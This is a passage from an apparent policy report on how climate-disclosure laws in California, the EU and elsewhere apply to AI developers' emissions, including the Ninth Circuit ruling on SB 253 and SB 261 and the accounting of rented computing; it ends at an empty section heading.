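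Fast-growing developers may not have had to report in the first round, however. The statute applies to revenue in the previous fiscal year, but CARB's *California Climate Disclosures* (2026), the regulation that the state's air regulator proposed in July 2026, uses the lower of the previous two years, which for the first reports are 2024 and 2025. A developer with revenue of $600 million in 2024 and $5 billion in 2025 would not have to report until 2027. Anthropic may be in this position, since by its own account its annualised revenue reached about $1 billion only at the start of 2025, so it would not necessarily have broken the law if it filed nothing in November.

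### What companies owe, and when

California's SB 253 requires the companies it covers to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026. It adds Scope 3 from 2027, though the California Air Resources Board planned to start with only five categories, as Akin Gump's *California SB 253* (2026) explains. The figures must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the most widely used set of accounting standards for emissions, and an independent firm must check them. A parent company may file one report for all its subsidiaries, so SpaceX could combine the emissions of its AI data centres with those of its rockets and satellites.

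CARB postponed the first reporting deadline because its regulations were late. The legislature originally told CARB to write them by January 2025, then gave it until July, and CARB missed that date as well. In February 2026 it adopted a reporting deadline of 10 August, but in June it withdrew the rules and moved the deadline to 10 November. The final regulation took effect on 12 October, 29 days before the deadline, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026). CARB plans to keep 10 November as the deadline in later years, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *CARB Holds July 2026 Public Workshop*.

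CARB made reporting easy in the first year. A company could send whatever figures it had or was already collecting on 5 December 2024, audited or not. CARB recommended that a company with no figures, and none being collected, send a letter on its letterhead saying so, and several had sent one by September.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. CARB can fine a company up to $500,000 per reporting year for filing late, not filing or otherwise breaking the law, and it must take good-faith efforts into account. The maximum fine is 0.05 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. Bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive to report, particularly for a developer that presents itself as responsible.

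### Whether the first reports are public

No first report from OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX had been found by 5 December 2026. The companies may still have filed, because the statute gives CARB 90 days from receipt to put a report online. A report filed on 10 November should be public by 8 February 2027.

The reports may be disappointing when they appear. Any of the three companies that had no data in December 2024 could have sent only the letter. Anthropic plausibly did so, since it was still measuring its footprint in August 2026. Even a full report would normally cover 2025, because companies report on the previous fiscal year. It would leave out emissions from the growth in computing during 2026, including any from data centres that opened that year.

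### What the Ninth Circuit decided

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to stop both laws in 2024, arguing in part that they violate the First Amendment, which protects companies as well as people from having to voice the government's views. Otis Wright, a district judge in Los Angeles, declined to block either law while the case continued. The groups appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which suspended SB 261 in November 2025 and issued its full ruling on 9 November 2026. It let Scope 1 and 2 reporting go ahead, but found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional.

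The outcome depended on how closely the judges examined each requirement. American courts give the government more freedom to regulate commercial speech than other speech. Commercial speech includes factual statements connected with a sale or investment. A rule on it usually must advance a substantial public interest without restricting or compelling much more speech than necessary. Most other rules that compel speech face strict scrutiny, which few rules survive. The government must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so.

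The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion compares them to "product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court accepted that California has a substantial interest in informing investors and cutting emissions. It relied on studies that found mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8 percent, similar to Downar's and Tomar's results.

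California also argued that the figures would protect consumers from misleading environmental claims. According to *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the court rejected this argument because the state had not shown that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people.

The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerns what other companies do. The court reasoned that a company could comply only by collecting data from its suppliers and customers or by using industry averages, and that neither would be accurate enough to justify compelling it to speak. The state could instead encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. The judges also thought that Scope 3 figures would do little to help investors assess a company's financial risks, and that California had offered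 no evidence that reporting these emissions reduces them.

This reasoning applies poorly to rented computing. A developer that rents a whole data centre knows who owns it, and the owner can read the electricity meter. The contract may be one of the developer's largest expenses, so an investor has good reason to ask what powers the site. The court's concern about accuracy applies better to emissions from making chips, because chips pass through many suppliers before anyone installs a server. But the judges considered Scope 3 as a whole, as the law defines it. Morrison Foerster expects that the legislature may try again in 2027. A law limited to large computing contracts might stand a better chance.

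SB 261 would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on their climate-related financial risks and how they plan to manage them. The three judges agreed that this goes beyond facts, because a company would have to predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect its strategy, which the court considered a matter of political opinion. Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that Judge Mark Bennett agreed with the majority on SB 261 but would have blocked SB 253 completely.

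### What could still change

The ruling is preliminary, and SB 253 could still be struck down or upheld. Judge Wright must now decide whether the Scope 3 requirement is severable, meaning that the rest of the law can stand without it. If it is not, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements will probably be struck down too. California has a good argument for severability, because the statute has a clause requiring courts to keep any part that can work alone, and the 2026 reports did not need Scope 3 figures. However, California courts also consider whether the legislature would have passed the rest of the law by itself.

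The two sides can then argue the whole case before Wright, and the Chamber of Commerce has said it will seek permanent injunctions. Either side could also ask a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the deadline for asking at about 23 November. The Dispute Index's timeline of the case, last updated on 23 November, lists nothing after the ruling. The Supreme Court could later take the case.

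### Why the ruling matters for rented computing

Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power, they may be able to classify most of their emissions as Scope 3. Raimonde and Maxwell noted in August that this could delay the figures until 2027. The ruling has made that possible one-year delay indefinite.

Suppose a developer rents a data centre that can draw 500 megawatts, including cooling, and uses 80 percent of that on average. It would use about 3.5 terawatt-hours a year. At 369 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the average for the American grid, generating that electricity emits about 1.3 million tonnes. The contract and an accounting choice determine whether those emissions appear in the developer's report.

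Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a company can decide which emissions are its own by looking at control, and it may choose between two kinds. It has operational control of a site if it has full authority to set the policies for running it. It has financial control if it can direct the site's finances and operations in order to profit from them. (A company may instead count a share of emissions in proportion to its ownership.)

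The choice between operational and financial control matters most for an operating lease, an ordinary rental in which the owner keeps most of the risks and rewards of ownership. A tenant that uses operational control normally counts the building as its own and reports the electricity under Scope 2. It can use Scope 3 instead if it shows that it doesn't have operational control and explains why. A tenant that uses financial control reports the electricity under Scope 3, because the owner keeps financial control. The owner doesn't have to choose the same approach as the tenant.

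If the developer instead buys cloud computing time on servers that a company such as Microsoft owns and runs, it controls neither the building nor the machines, so it counts the emissions under Scope 3, as those of a purchased service.

The table shows where the 1.3 million tonnes would go if California covered both companies and enforced only Scopes 1 and 2.

| Contract and method | Developer's report | Owner's report | What the public would see |
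|---|---|---|---|
| Operating lease, both use operational control | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | 1.3 million tonnes in the developer's total |
| Operating lease, both use financial control | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | 1.3 million tonnes within the owner's total |
| Operating lease, developer uses financial control and owner uses operational control | Scope 3 | Scope 3 | Nothing |
| Operating lease, developer uses operational control and owner uses financial control | Scope 2 | Scope 2 | The same 1.3 million tonnes twice |
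| Cloud contract | Scope 3 | Scope 2 | 1.3 million tonnes within the owner's total |

When the emissions from a developer's computing appear only in the data centre owner's total, a reader can't connect them with the developer. A large cloud company serves thousands of other customers from its data centres, and SB 253 doesn't require it to name the ones responsible for its emissions. The owner might also be exempt from reporting because it is a foreign company or has too little revenue, and then the emissions from a cloud contract wouldn't appear in California's records at all.

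Better Data Center Project's central estimate is that generating electricity for Anthropic's data centres will cause 32 million tonnes of emissions in 2028. Anthropic's Californian report for that year could include almost all of those emissions or hardly any, depending on the contracts and the accounting method.

On-site gas power can change which emissions a company must report. If Anthropic runs the gas-fired generators it bought in November 2026, their emissions will count as Scope 1, and it will have to report them even if it rents the servers they power. If a landlord runs the generators, Anthropic will be in the same position as a tenant at Colossus.

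CARB might be able to close part of this gap without reviving Scope 3 reporting. Mondaq (2026) reports that a CARB workshop in March discussed how companies should set their organisational boundaries, as one possible subject for future rules. If CARB required all companies to use operational control, more leased data centres would fall under their tenants' Scope 2, and the mismatches in the table would disappear. Cloud contracts would still fall under Scope 3. Business groups, which have just won a similar argument, might also object that the rule compelled companies to report on sites they do not really run.

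### Europe's narrower directive

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) may eventually give the public the Scope 3 figures that California now cannot. It requires companies to report their environmental and social impacts as well as the financial risks they face. The EU adopted it in 2022 and narrowed it substantially in early 2026, after complaints about the burden on business and, according to Raimonde and Maxwell, pressure from the Trump administration.

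The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive would originally have covered large EU companies with as few as 250 employees. The amended version covers those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly turnover. The first companies required to report, mainly large listed ones, already do so, and will continue if they remain above the new thresholds. Other companies above the thresholds will publish their first reports in 2028, covering the 2027 fiscal year.

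A group based outside the EU has to report if its EU turnover exceeds €450 million (previously €150 million) in each of two consecutive years and it has an EU subsidiary or branch with more than €200 million in turnover. The subsidiary or branch publishes the first report in 2029, covering the 2028 fiscal year. An American AI developer with a large European business could therefore have to publish its worldwide emissions, including those from rented computing. Raimonde and Maxwell note that the EU could delay or weaken the rules again.

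Google's 2026 environmental report was its eleventh, so the series began years before the EU directive existed. Marketplace therefore overstates the directive's influence when it suggests that Google and Microsoft publish their totals because of EU requirements. The EU's rules make more difference to a company that has never published its emissions.

### The international standard, IFRS S2

Many other countries base their rules on IFRS S2, a climate reporting standard that the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued in 2023. The ISSB is part of the IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards are used by listed companies in most countries outside the US. The ISSB cannot require companies to report, so IFRS S2 is legally binding only where a government or stock-market regulator adopts it.

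Under the standard, companies report their Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions, generally measured under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, and explain how climate change could affect their finances. The standard is meant for investors, and companies can leave out information that would not matter to investors' decisions. The CSRD also covers a company's effects on the outside world, so it can require figures that investors would not need.

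Countries have adopted IFRS S2 in different ways. In 2025, Australia began phasing in its own mandatory version, which covers both listed and unlisted companies, starting with the largest. Brazil and Turkey require reports from many listed companies, banks or other large businesses. Japan is phasing in a closely related standard for the biggest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Singapore and Hong Kong have built parts of IFRS S2 into their listing rules, which for many companies cover Scope 1 and 2 emissions before Scope 3. Some other governments have kept the standard voluntary.

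These laws affect an American AI developer mainly through its foreign subsidiaries or a share listing abroad. An Australian subsidiary, for example, reports on its own business, which may be just a sales office and some purchased computing. Its report would not normally include the emissions from training a model in Texas for customers worldwide, although a share of them could belong in the subsidiary's Scope 3. California's SB 261 could also have applied to American developers, who could have used IFRS S2 for their reports, but the ruling has blocked that law.

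### The retreat in Washington

The US has no federal rule in force that requires listed companies to tell investors their total emissions. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, adopted a rule that would have required larger listed companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions if investors would consider them important. The SEC had dropped Scope 3 from an earlier draft. It suspended the rule within weeks, when states and businesses sued, and under the Trump administration it stopped defending the rule in court.

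The SEC then proposed to withdraw its climate disclosure rule. Duman's *SEC Climate Disclosure Rule Heads for Rescission as California's Reporting Deadline Arrives* (2026) gives 3 August 2026 as the deadline for public comments. Withdrawal could lead to another lawsuit, this time from the rule's supporters. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates question whether the reversal is legal.

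The SEC rule would have mattered more for AI in 2026 than when the commission adopted it, because SpaceX and Anthropic have since sold shares to the public. It would eventually have required them to report emissions in the same annual filings as their profits. It would still have left out emissions from rented computing, though, because it also stopped at Scope 2.

### No separate figure for AI

These laws require a company or group to report its total emissions for each scope, so even full compliance would not reveal the emissions of Claude, ChatGPT or any other model. Like voluntary inventories, the reports can lack a separate line for AI.

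CARB encourages companies to break their emissions down further by category and gas, for example by reporting methane separately from carbon dioxide, but it does not suggest a breakdown by AI model. CARB could not easily demand more detail, because SB 253 requires companies to report only the three scopes of emissions as the Greenhouse Gas Protocol defines them.

A total can be misleading even if the company works only on AI. If a developer reports 1.3 million tonnes under Scope 2 one year and 2.6 million the next, it may have doubled its computing, or it may have replaced a cloud contract with a lease on a similar data centre. In the second case, emissions it was already causing through the cloud provider would have moved into its Scope 2 total.

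## Laws that ask for data on AI models and data centres

The EU collects figures that reflect the footprint of AI more closely than any company-wide total. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to document the energy consumption of their models, and its Energy Efficiency Directive requires data-centre operators to report on each large site. Few other governments ask for as much data, but neither EU law requires a figure in CO2e, and officials keep most of what they receive confidential.

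### The energy entry in the AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation for each model and keep it up to date. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model", as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. Providers must also document those resources and the training time, so an official could check whether the energy figure is plausible.

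It is unclear whether the entry includes inference. A literal reading would include it, because a model consumes energy whenever it answers a prompt. But the entry appears in a part of the annex about the model's development. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, read it as a rule about training and note that the act doesn't mention inference.

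On that reading, the documentation could leave out most of a model's energy use. In tests that Ebert and colleagues cite, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, used on average 30 times as much energy as other models. Developing a model also takes computing beyond the final training run. By one estimate in the same paper, final training runs took 5.7 percent of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5 percent.

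For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the act asks for the computing used in training but not the energy.

The documentation duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the "digital omnibus", mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The package left the energy entry unchanged.

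Providers of open models are exempt if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights (the numbers that training produces), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 calculations. Outsiders can run an open model on their own hardware and measure the energy it uses to answer prompts, so the exemption has little effect on what they can learn about that energy use. They can't measure the energy used to train the model, and the act doesn't require exempt providers to record it.

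### What the Code of Practice adds

The Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. Signatories fill in a Model Documentation Form, which already had a section on energy consumption in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In the final form, they report the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and how they measured or estimated it. If a provider can't make an estimate because a hardware or computing supplier won't share the information, it can omit the figure and describe what is missing. This exception could matter a great deal for developers that rent their computing.

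The form also covers inference, but providers report it as an amount of computation instead of energy. The provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and gives the number of calculations it takes. Converting that into energy requires knowing how efficient the hardware is. If the task takes 10^17 calculations, chips that perform 10^12 per joule use about 28 watt-hours, and chips half as efficient use about 56. The result excludes cooling and doesn't show how many prompts the model answers in a year.

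Most major AI companies signed the code, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Ebert and colleagues point out that a provider can leave the code at any time and show in another way that it complies with the act. A provider that dislikes the inference question has a decent argument for taking this route, because the question is based on the annex's passage about development.

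### Who sees the documentation

A provider has to hand over its energy figure only when the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or a national authority asks for it, and those authorities must keep it confidential. The provider doesn't have to give the figure to researchers or the public. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some documentation, but the list of what they receive, in Annex XII, doesn't include energy.

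Even the AI Office could not work out a model's emissions from the energy figure alone. If a provider documents 50,000 megawatt-hours for training, the emissions would be roughly 18,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at the American grid's average intensity, but 1,500 tonnes on a grid supplied mostly by hydroelectric dams, at 30 grams per kilowatt-hour. The annex doesn't require providers to report where the training took place or the emissions from making the chips. Ebert and colleagues want the EU to add the location of computing and the energy used in inference to the requirements, and to make both public.

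Giving the AI Office a confidential figure also has little effect on a provider's reputation, because customers can't use it to tell an efficient model from a wasteful one. But a provider covered by the act should now have at least an estimate, so if it publishes nothing, customers have more reason to think it chose not to.

Providers might object that publication would expose trade secrets. Ebert and colleagues answer that rivals could not work out a provider's hardware and software from its energy use, because too many other things affect the figure, including how the provider groups prompts and how often it reuses stored answers. This is convincing for a per-prompt figure alone, but a rival could combine that figure with a yearly total to estimate how many prompts the provider handles. Ebert and colleagues also recommend publishing the number of prompts, which would make such estimates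 unnecessary, but providers would probably oppose this.

The Commission has consulted AI companies and their suppliers on how to measure energy use and emissions in both training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The work could eventually lead to a common method of measurement and a public energy and emissions label for AI.

### What data centres report to the EU

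The EU's data-centre scheme comes from the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), written under powers the directive gives the Commission, sets out the details. It applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, which is low for AI, since some new sites draw a thousand times as much. Operators had to send their first reports by 15 September 2024, and the deadline has been 15 May in each year since. Each report covers the previous calendar year.

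Operators report these figures for every site:

- total energy consumption, and the part that the computing equipment uses
- water use, including how much of it is drinking water
- waste heat that others reuse, and its temperature
- renewable energy, divided into on-site generation, long-term purchase contracts and certificates
- the capacity of servers and storage, and the volume of data traffic

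The Commission uses the reported data to calculate four ratios: PUE, water use per unit of computing energy, the share of energy reused as heat, and the share of renewable energy. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the data as including CO2 emissions, but the regulation lists no emissions figure. An official could estimate a site's emissions from its energy use and location, but not the emissions from constructing the building and making the servers.

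Like the figures that companies publish for their own sites, the reports don't separate AI from other computing. If an AI developer rents space for its own servers, the landlord files the report. The regulation allows the landlord to collect its customers' data through an anonymous system, so a developer that rents all its European computing could be missing from the database even if every landlord reports on time.

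A large share of the data centres that should report have not done so, though sources disagree on the numbers. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) says about 770 data centres reported, or 36 percent of those eligible, which implies that roughly 2,100 should have. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable. *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026) instead gives 770 as the number of sites that must report, and cites a Commission official as saying that half of them did so in 2026. The first account of the 770 seems more likely, because it rests on the EU's own data and gives a matching percentage.

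### What the public can see

The regulation requires the European Commission to publish totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole, which it does on an online dashboard. The totals cover the number of sites, their installed power, and their energy and water use. The averages cover the four ratios, with breakdowns by size and type of data centre where a category contains at least three sites.

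The largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so it can group a 500-megawatt AI campus with an ordinary 10-megawatt data centre. The averages also weight each site by its total energy use. Suppose a country has one site with 500 megawatts of computing and a PUE of 1.1, and ten sites with 11 megawatts each and a PUE of 1.6, all running at full power. The published average would be about 1.22, which does not match the PUE of any of the sites.

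### The dispute over confidentiality

The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, already limited publication to aggregated data. Early in 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed adding the same article. It classified all information on individual data centres as confidential, which would also block freedom of information requests. The final text of March 2024 included their article almost word for word. Schmidt and Joyner revealed this in April 2026 for Investigate Europe, a team of journalists that published the story with the Guardian and other newspapers.

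The clause, Article 5(5), treats the data on every site as information "affecting the commercial interests of operators and owners". It binds the Commission and national governments. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the figures confidential. Operators may still publish their own figures, as Microsoft has begun to do for some of its data centres.

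Microsoft told the journalists that it supports more transparency and is taking steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope didn't respond. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission had analysed many comments on the subject and adopted a text reflecting them. According to Schmidt and Joyner's sources, the Commission also feared that operators would stop reporting if it published data on individual sites. That fear is understandable, but most operators have not reported even with the promise of secrecy.

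The companies' argument is stronger for some figures than for others. If an operator reported 100 megawatts of installed computing power and 438 gigawatt-hours of computing energy in a year, a customer could work out that the equipment ran at half its maximum power on average. The customer could then guess that the operator had spare capacity and bargain for a lower price. Figures for water use or waste heat would reveal much less. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, told the journalists that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection.

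She was one of ten legal scholars who told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several pointed to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* argues separately, from EU law, that a delegated regulation may not contradict the directive it implements. The Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make operators publish information on their data centres, with an exception for trade secrets. The regulation extends that exception to all the data centre information the authorities hold.

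The convention gives governments less room to withhold information on emissions for commercial reasons than other environmental information. This distinction could make the scholars' position harder to defend, because the database contains energy and water figures but no emissions, which the Commission did not ask operators to report.

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reported that the Commission was revising the regulation but had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact. Reporters working with Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, requested the full data in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission. *Data Centre Silence* (Lighthouse Reports, 2026) describes the response as "a wall of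 silence". In September the newsroom announced that it was taking the dispute to the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee, which can find that the EU has broken the treaty but can't strike down the regulation.

### Labels for individual data centres

On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme that would give the public some information about individual data centres. Sites above 500 kilowatts would display labels rated from A to G, like those on refrigerators. Parliament and the member states had two months to examine the rules before they could take effect. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels are expected in 2027 and a review at the end of 2028.

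The European Commission's March draft of the *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) bases a data centre's energy class on its power usage effectiveness (PUE). A site needs a PUE of 1.15 or less for an A and 1.25 or less for a B, so a 5-megawatt data centre and a 500-megawatt one could both get an A. The labels would tell residents how efficiently a site uses power and water but not how much it uses, which is why Lighthouse Reports argues that they "conceal more than they reveal".

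The scheme also rates clean energy. Mereu relays a criticism by the news site EUobserver that operators can count certificates for renewable electricity generated at any time in the same year. A data centre that uses 100 gigawatt-hours, 40 of them from gas plants at night, can buy certificates for 100 gigawatt-hours of solar power and report a renewable share of 100 percent. The gas plants emit as much as before, so a good label doesn't reliably indicate low emissions.

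*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) reports the objection of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that uniform criteria ignore differences in climate and water supply. A data centre in southern Spain needs more cooling than an equally well-designed one in Sweden, so it may get a worse class. That class would be unfair as a judgement of the engineers, but it is less of a problem for a reader who wants to know how much energy goes into cooling, because the Spanish site does use more.

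The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards that sites would have to meet. Its public consultation runs until 14 December 2026, and the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) schedules the proposal for the second quarter of 2027. Mereu reports that the ideas under discussion include a PUE below 1.5 for existing sites and entirely renewable energy, both by 2030. The Commission is also trying to triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026) reported in November that the environmental commitments are voluntary in a leaked draft of an agreement to speed up construction.

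### The United States

No US federal law requires AI providers to report the energy use of their models. Senator Ed Markey proposed a bill in 2024 that would have ordered a government study of AI's environmental impacts and set up a system for reporting them. Brookings notes that reporting would have been voluntary, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Trump administration has since prioritised faster construction of data centres and issued an executive order against state AI laws that conflict with its policy.

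States have been more active, mostly on data centres. By July 2025, state legislators had introduced at least 60 bills on the centres' impacts, but Brookings found little meaningful change. Ebert and colleagues found no state that requires energy data on individual models. The closest is California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and makes developers publish a summary of their training data, but doesn't require them to disclose the energy or computing used in training.

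### Asia and other regions

Of the ten jurisdictions that Ebert and colleagues compare, only the EU requires information on individual models, and only the EU and Japan have mandatory reporting rules specific to the computing sector. Japan's Energy Conservation Act requires businesses that use a lot of energy, including data-centre companies, to report their consumption and plans for reducing it. The government wants data centres to reach a PUE of 1.4 by 2030, which the best 15 percent had already achieved in 2020. Companies that don't comply can face fines.

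China regulates how data centres perform but requires little disclosure. Its government has steered new sites towards western regions, where energy is more plentiful, and set goals for efficiency and low-carbon power. Ebert and colleagues found no specific transparency requirements for data centres or AI. A Chinese data centre might therefore be under more pressure to cut emissions than an American one, even if the public learns nothing about the emissions of either.

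Singapore makes large energy users report their consumption to the government and taxes facilities that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of CO2e a year. The tax applies to direct emissions, so a data centre that runs on grid electricity would rarely reach the threshold itself. India's energy law lets the government set efficiency rules for energy-intensive businesses, but it had not designated data centres as energy-intensive when Ebert and colleagues wrote their survey. A bill in Brazil would require operators to report their yearly energy consumption.

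A United Arab Emirates law requires companies to report their emissions if their Scope 1 and 2 total exceeds 500,000 tonnes, according to Ebert and colleagues. OpenAI's planned Stargate UAE data centre would draw 1 gigawatt at first. If it ran at 80 percent of that power on electricity that emits 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, it would cause about 2.1 million tonnes of emissions a year. The operator would then have to report, but the law doesn't require a separate figure for OpenAI's models.

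| Law or scheme | What it covers | What it measures | Who sees the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | General-purpose models, except many open ones | Known or estimated energy consumption | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories' general-purpose models | Training energy and a benchmark of inference computation | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
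| EU Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 | Data centres of at least 500 kilowatts | Energy, water, waste heat and renewable energy | Commission and national governments; the public sees totals and averages |
| EU rating scheme (first labels expected in 2027) | Individual data centres above 500 kilowatts | Efficiency classes from A to G | The public |
| Japan's Energy Conservation Act | Large energy users, including data-centre companies | Energy use and plans to reduce it | The government |
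| Singapore's Energy Conservation Act | Large energy users | Energy use | The government |

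## What publishing gains with regulators, and the legal risks

Few laws require a provider to publish a model's footprint, so a provider that publishes one is acting early. Supporters of disclosure expect it to help the provider prepare for later laws, shape the standard behind them, compete for public contracts and get permission to build. There is little evidence so far for any of these gains. Publishing also creates a legal risk, because a court or regulator can test a company's public claims, but a company that publishes nothing can face legal trouble too.

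### Being ready for later laws

Measuring emissions takes a long time at a company that rents its computing, because the electricity data belongs to its landlords. If a developer signs a five-year lease in 2026 that doesn't oblige the landlord to share data, the lease will still be running in 2028, the first year that large non-European groups must report on under the EU's reporting directive. A developer that had started measuring earlier would probably have noticed the problem before signing.

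This advantage comes from measuring, however, and a company can measure without publishing. Publishing adds only outside criticism, which may reveal a mistake before an auditor or regulator finds it.

Early preparation can also be wasted. The US securities regulator's climate rule and California's Scope 3 requirement, for example, never took effect. In the first year, California's rules favoured companies that had not measured their emissions, since they could send a letter instead of figures. Because these laws require company totals, a provider that has calculated the footprint of one prompt still has most of the work to do.

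### Influence over the standard

A provider that publishes a detailed method may hope that regulators will copy it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) suggests making two figures compulsory, the impact of training a model and the additional impact of using it. Both figures would follow recognised international standards, and buyers could eventually compare models by a score. Google hoped that other companies would adopt the method behind its figure for a Gemini prompt. Amazon's sustainability chief has asked for a single standard that works across companies and countries.

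Each company would benefit from its own proposal. Mistral wants electricity emissions calculated from the local grid average, which would help it because it can train on France's mostly nuclear power. It also reports that a model ten times bigger has roughly ten times the impact for the same amount of text, so a score would favour providers of small models. Google's method counts the company's clean-power contracts and leaves out training. If regulators adopted Mistral's approach, Google would have to publish a training figure, and its figure per prompt would probably rise. Amazon, which publishes the least of the large cloud companies, can cite the lack of a common standard as a reason to wait.

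Mistral would leave a third figure optional, the share of a model's lifecycle emissions that comes from inference. With all three figures, a rival could work out how much people use the model. If training caused 20,000 tonnes of CO2e, each response caused 1 gram and inference made up half the total, the model must have produced about 20 billion responses. Mistral describes the share as an internal indicator and doesn't mention this problem, but other providers would surely raise it.

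No law has yet adopted either company's method. Mistral has had some influence in France, where it did its study with ADEME, the state agency for the ecological transition. It planned to add the results to ADEME's public database of emissions figures, where other organisations could use them in their own calculations. But companies can also influence the law without publishing anything about their models, as Microsoft and DigitalEurope did when they got their confidentiality clause into the EU's data-centre rules.

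### Public contracts

Mistral also suggests that public institutions consider a model's size and efficiency when they choose a supplier. Governments buy a lot of software, so this could matter more to providers than the preferences of individual users. But no public buyer is known to score AI bids on developers' disclosed emissions.

Britain comes closest to rewarding disclosure. Since 2021 its central government has required bidders for contracts worth more than £5 million a year to publish a carbon reduction plan. The plan must give the bidder's Scope 1 and 2 emissions and five categories of Scope 3, including business travel and commuting. A company can be excluded for not having a plan, but it gets no extra points for low emissions. The five categories leave out purchased services, so a developer could satisfy the rule without counting the cloud computing it rents. It could also avoid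 publishing a plan itself by letting a cloud company or a reseller make the bid.

The EU's voluntary criteria for public bodies buying data-centre or cloud services allow extra points for efficient cooling and renewable power. They assess the building and its electricity, not the model. France may go further, because a 2021 law requires public buyers to include an environmental criterion in every contract award by August 2026 at the latest. A French ministry could use a published model footprint as that criterion, but it could equally choose another.

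The US government, by contrast, proposed requiring large federal contractors to disclose their emissions in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in January 2025. A developer that sells mainly to American agencies therefore gains nothing in procurement by publishing its emissions.

### Permission to build

Axios reported in July 2026 that opposition to data centres has made transparency more attractive to the industry, on the idea that officials and residents will trust a company more if it is open about its impact. Kaveh Madani, who directs the UN University's institute for water and the environment, argued in *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (UN University, 2026) that disclosure gives the industry "a golden chance" to correct wrong perceptions of AI. That would work best for a company whose real figures are lower than its critics' estimates.

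There is no good evidence that disclosure has sped up a permit. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre in 2024 without publishing an emissions total. A model's footprint also doesn't cover most of what neighbours ask about a site. Opponents could use a published figure against a project at a planning hearing, particularly if it is higher than expected.

American companies may soon have less reason to win over opponents with data, because those opponents may have fewer legal means to stop a project. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a law that speeds up permits for energy projects, including those that burn fossil fuels. It also scales back environmental protections that could have blocked data centres, according to Focal News' *OpenAI Hit with UN Human Rights Complaint Over AI's Climate Footprint* (2026).

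### No safe harbour for going first

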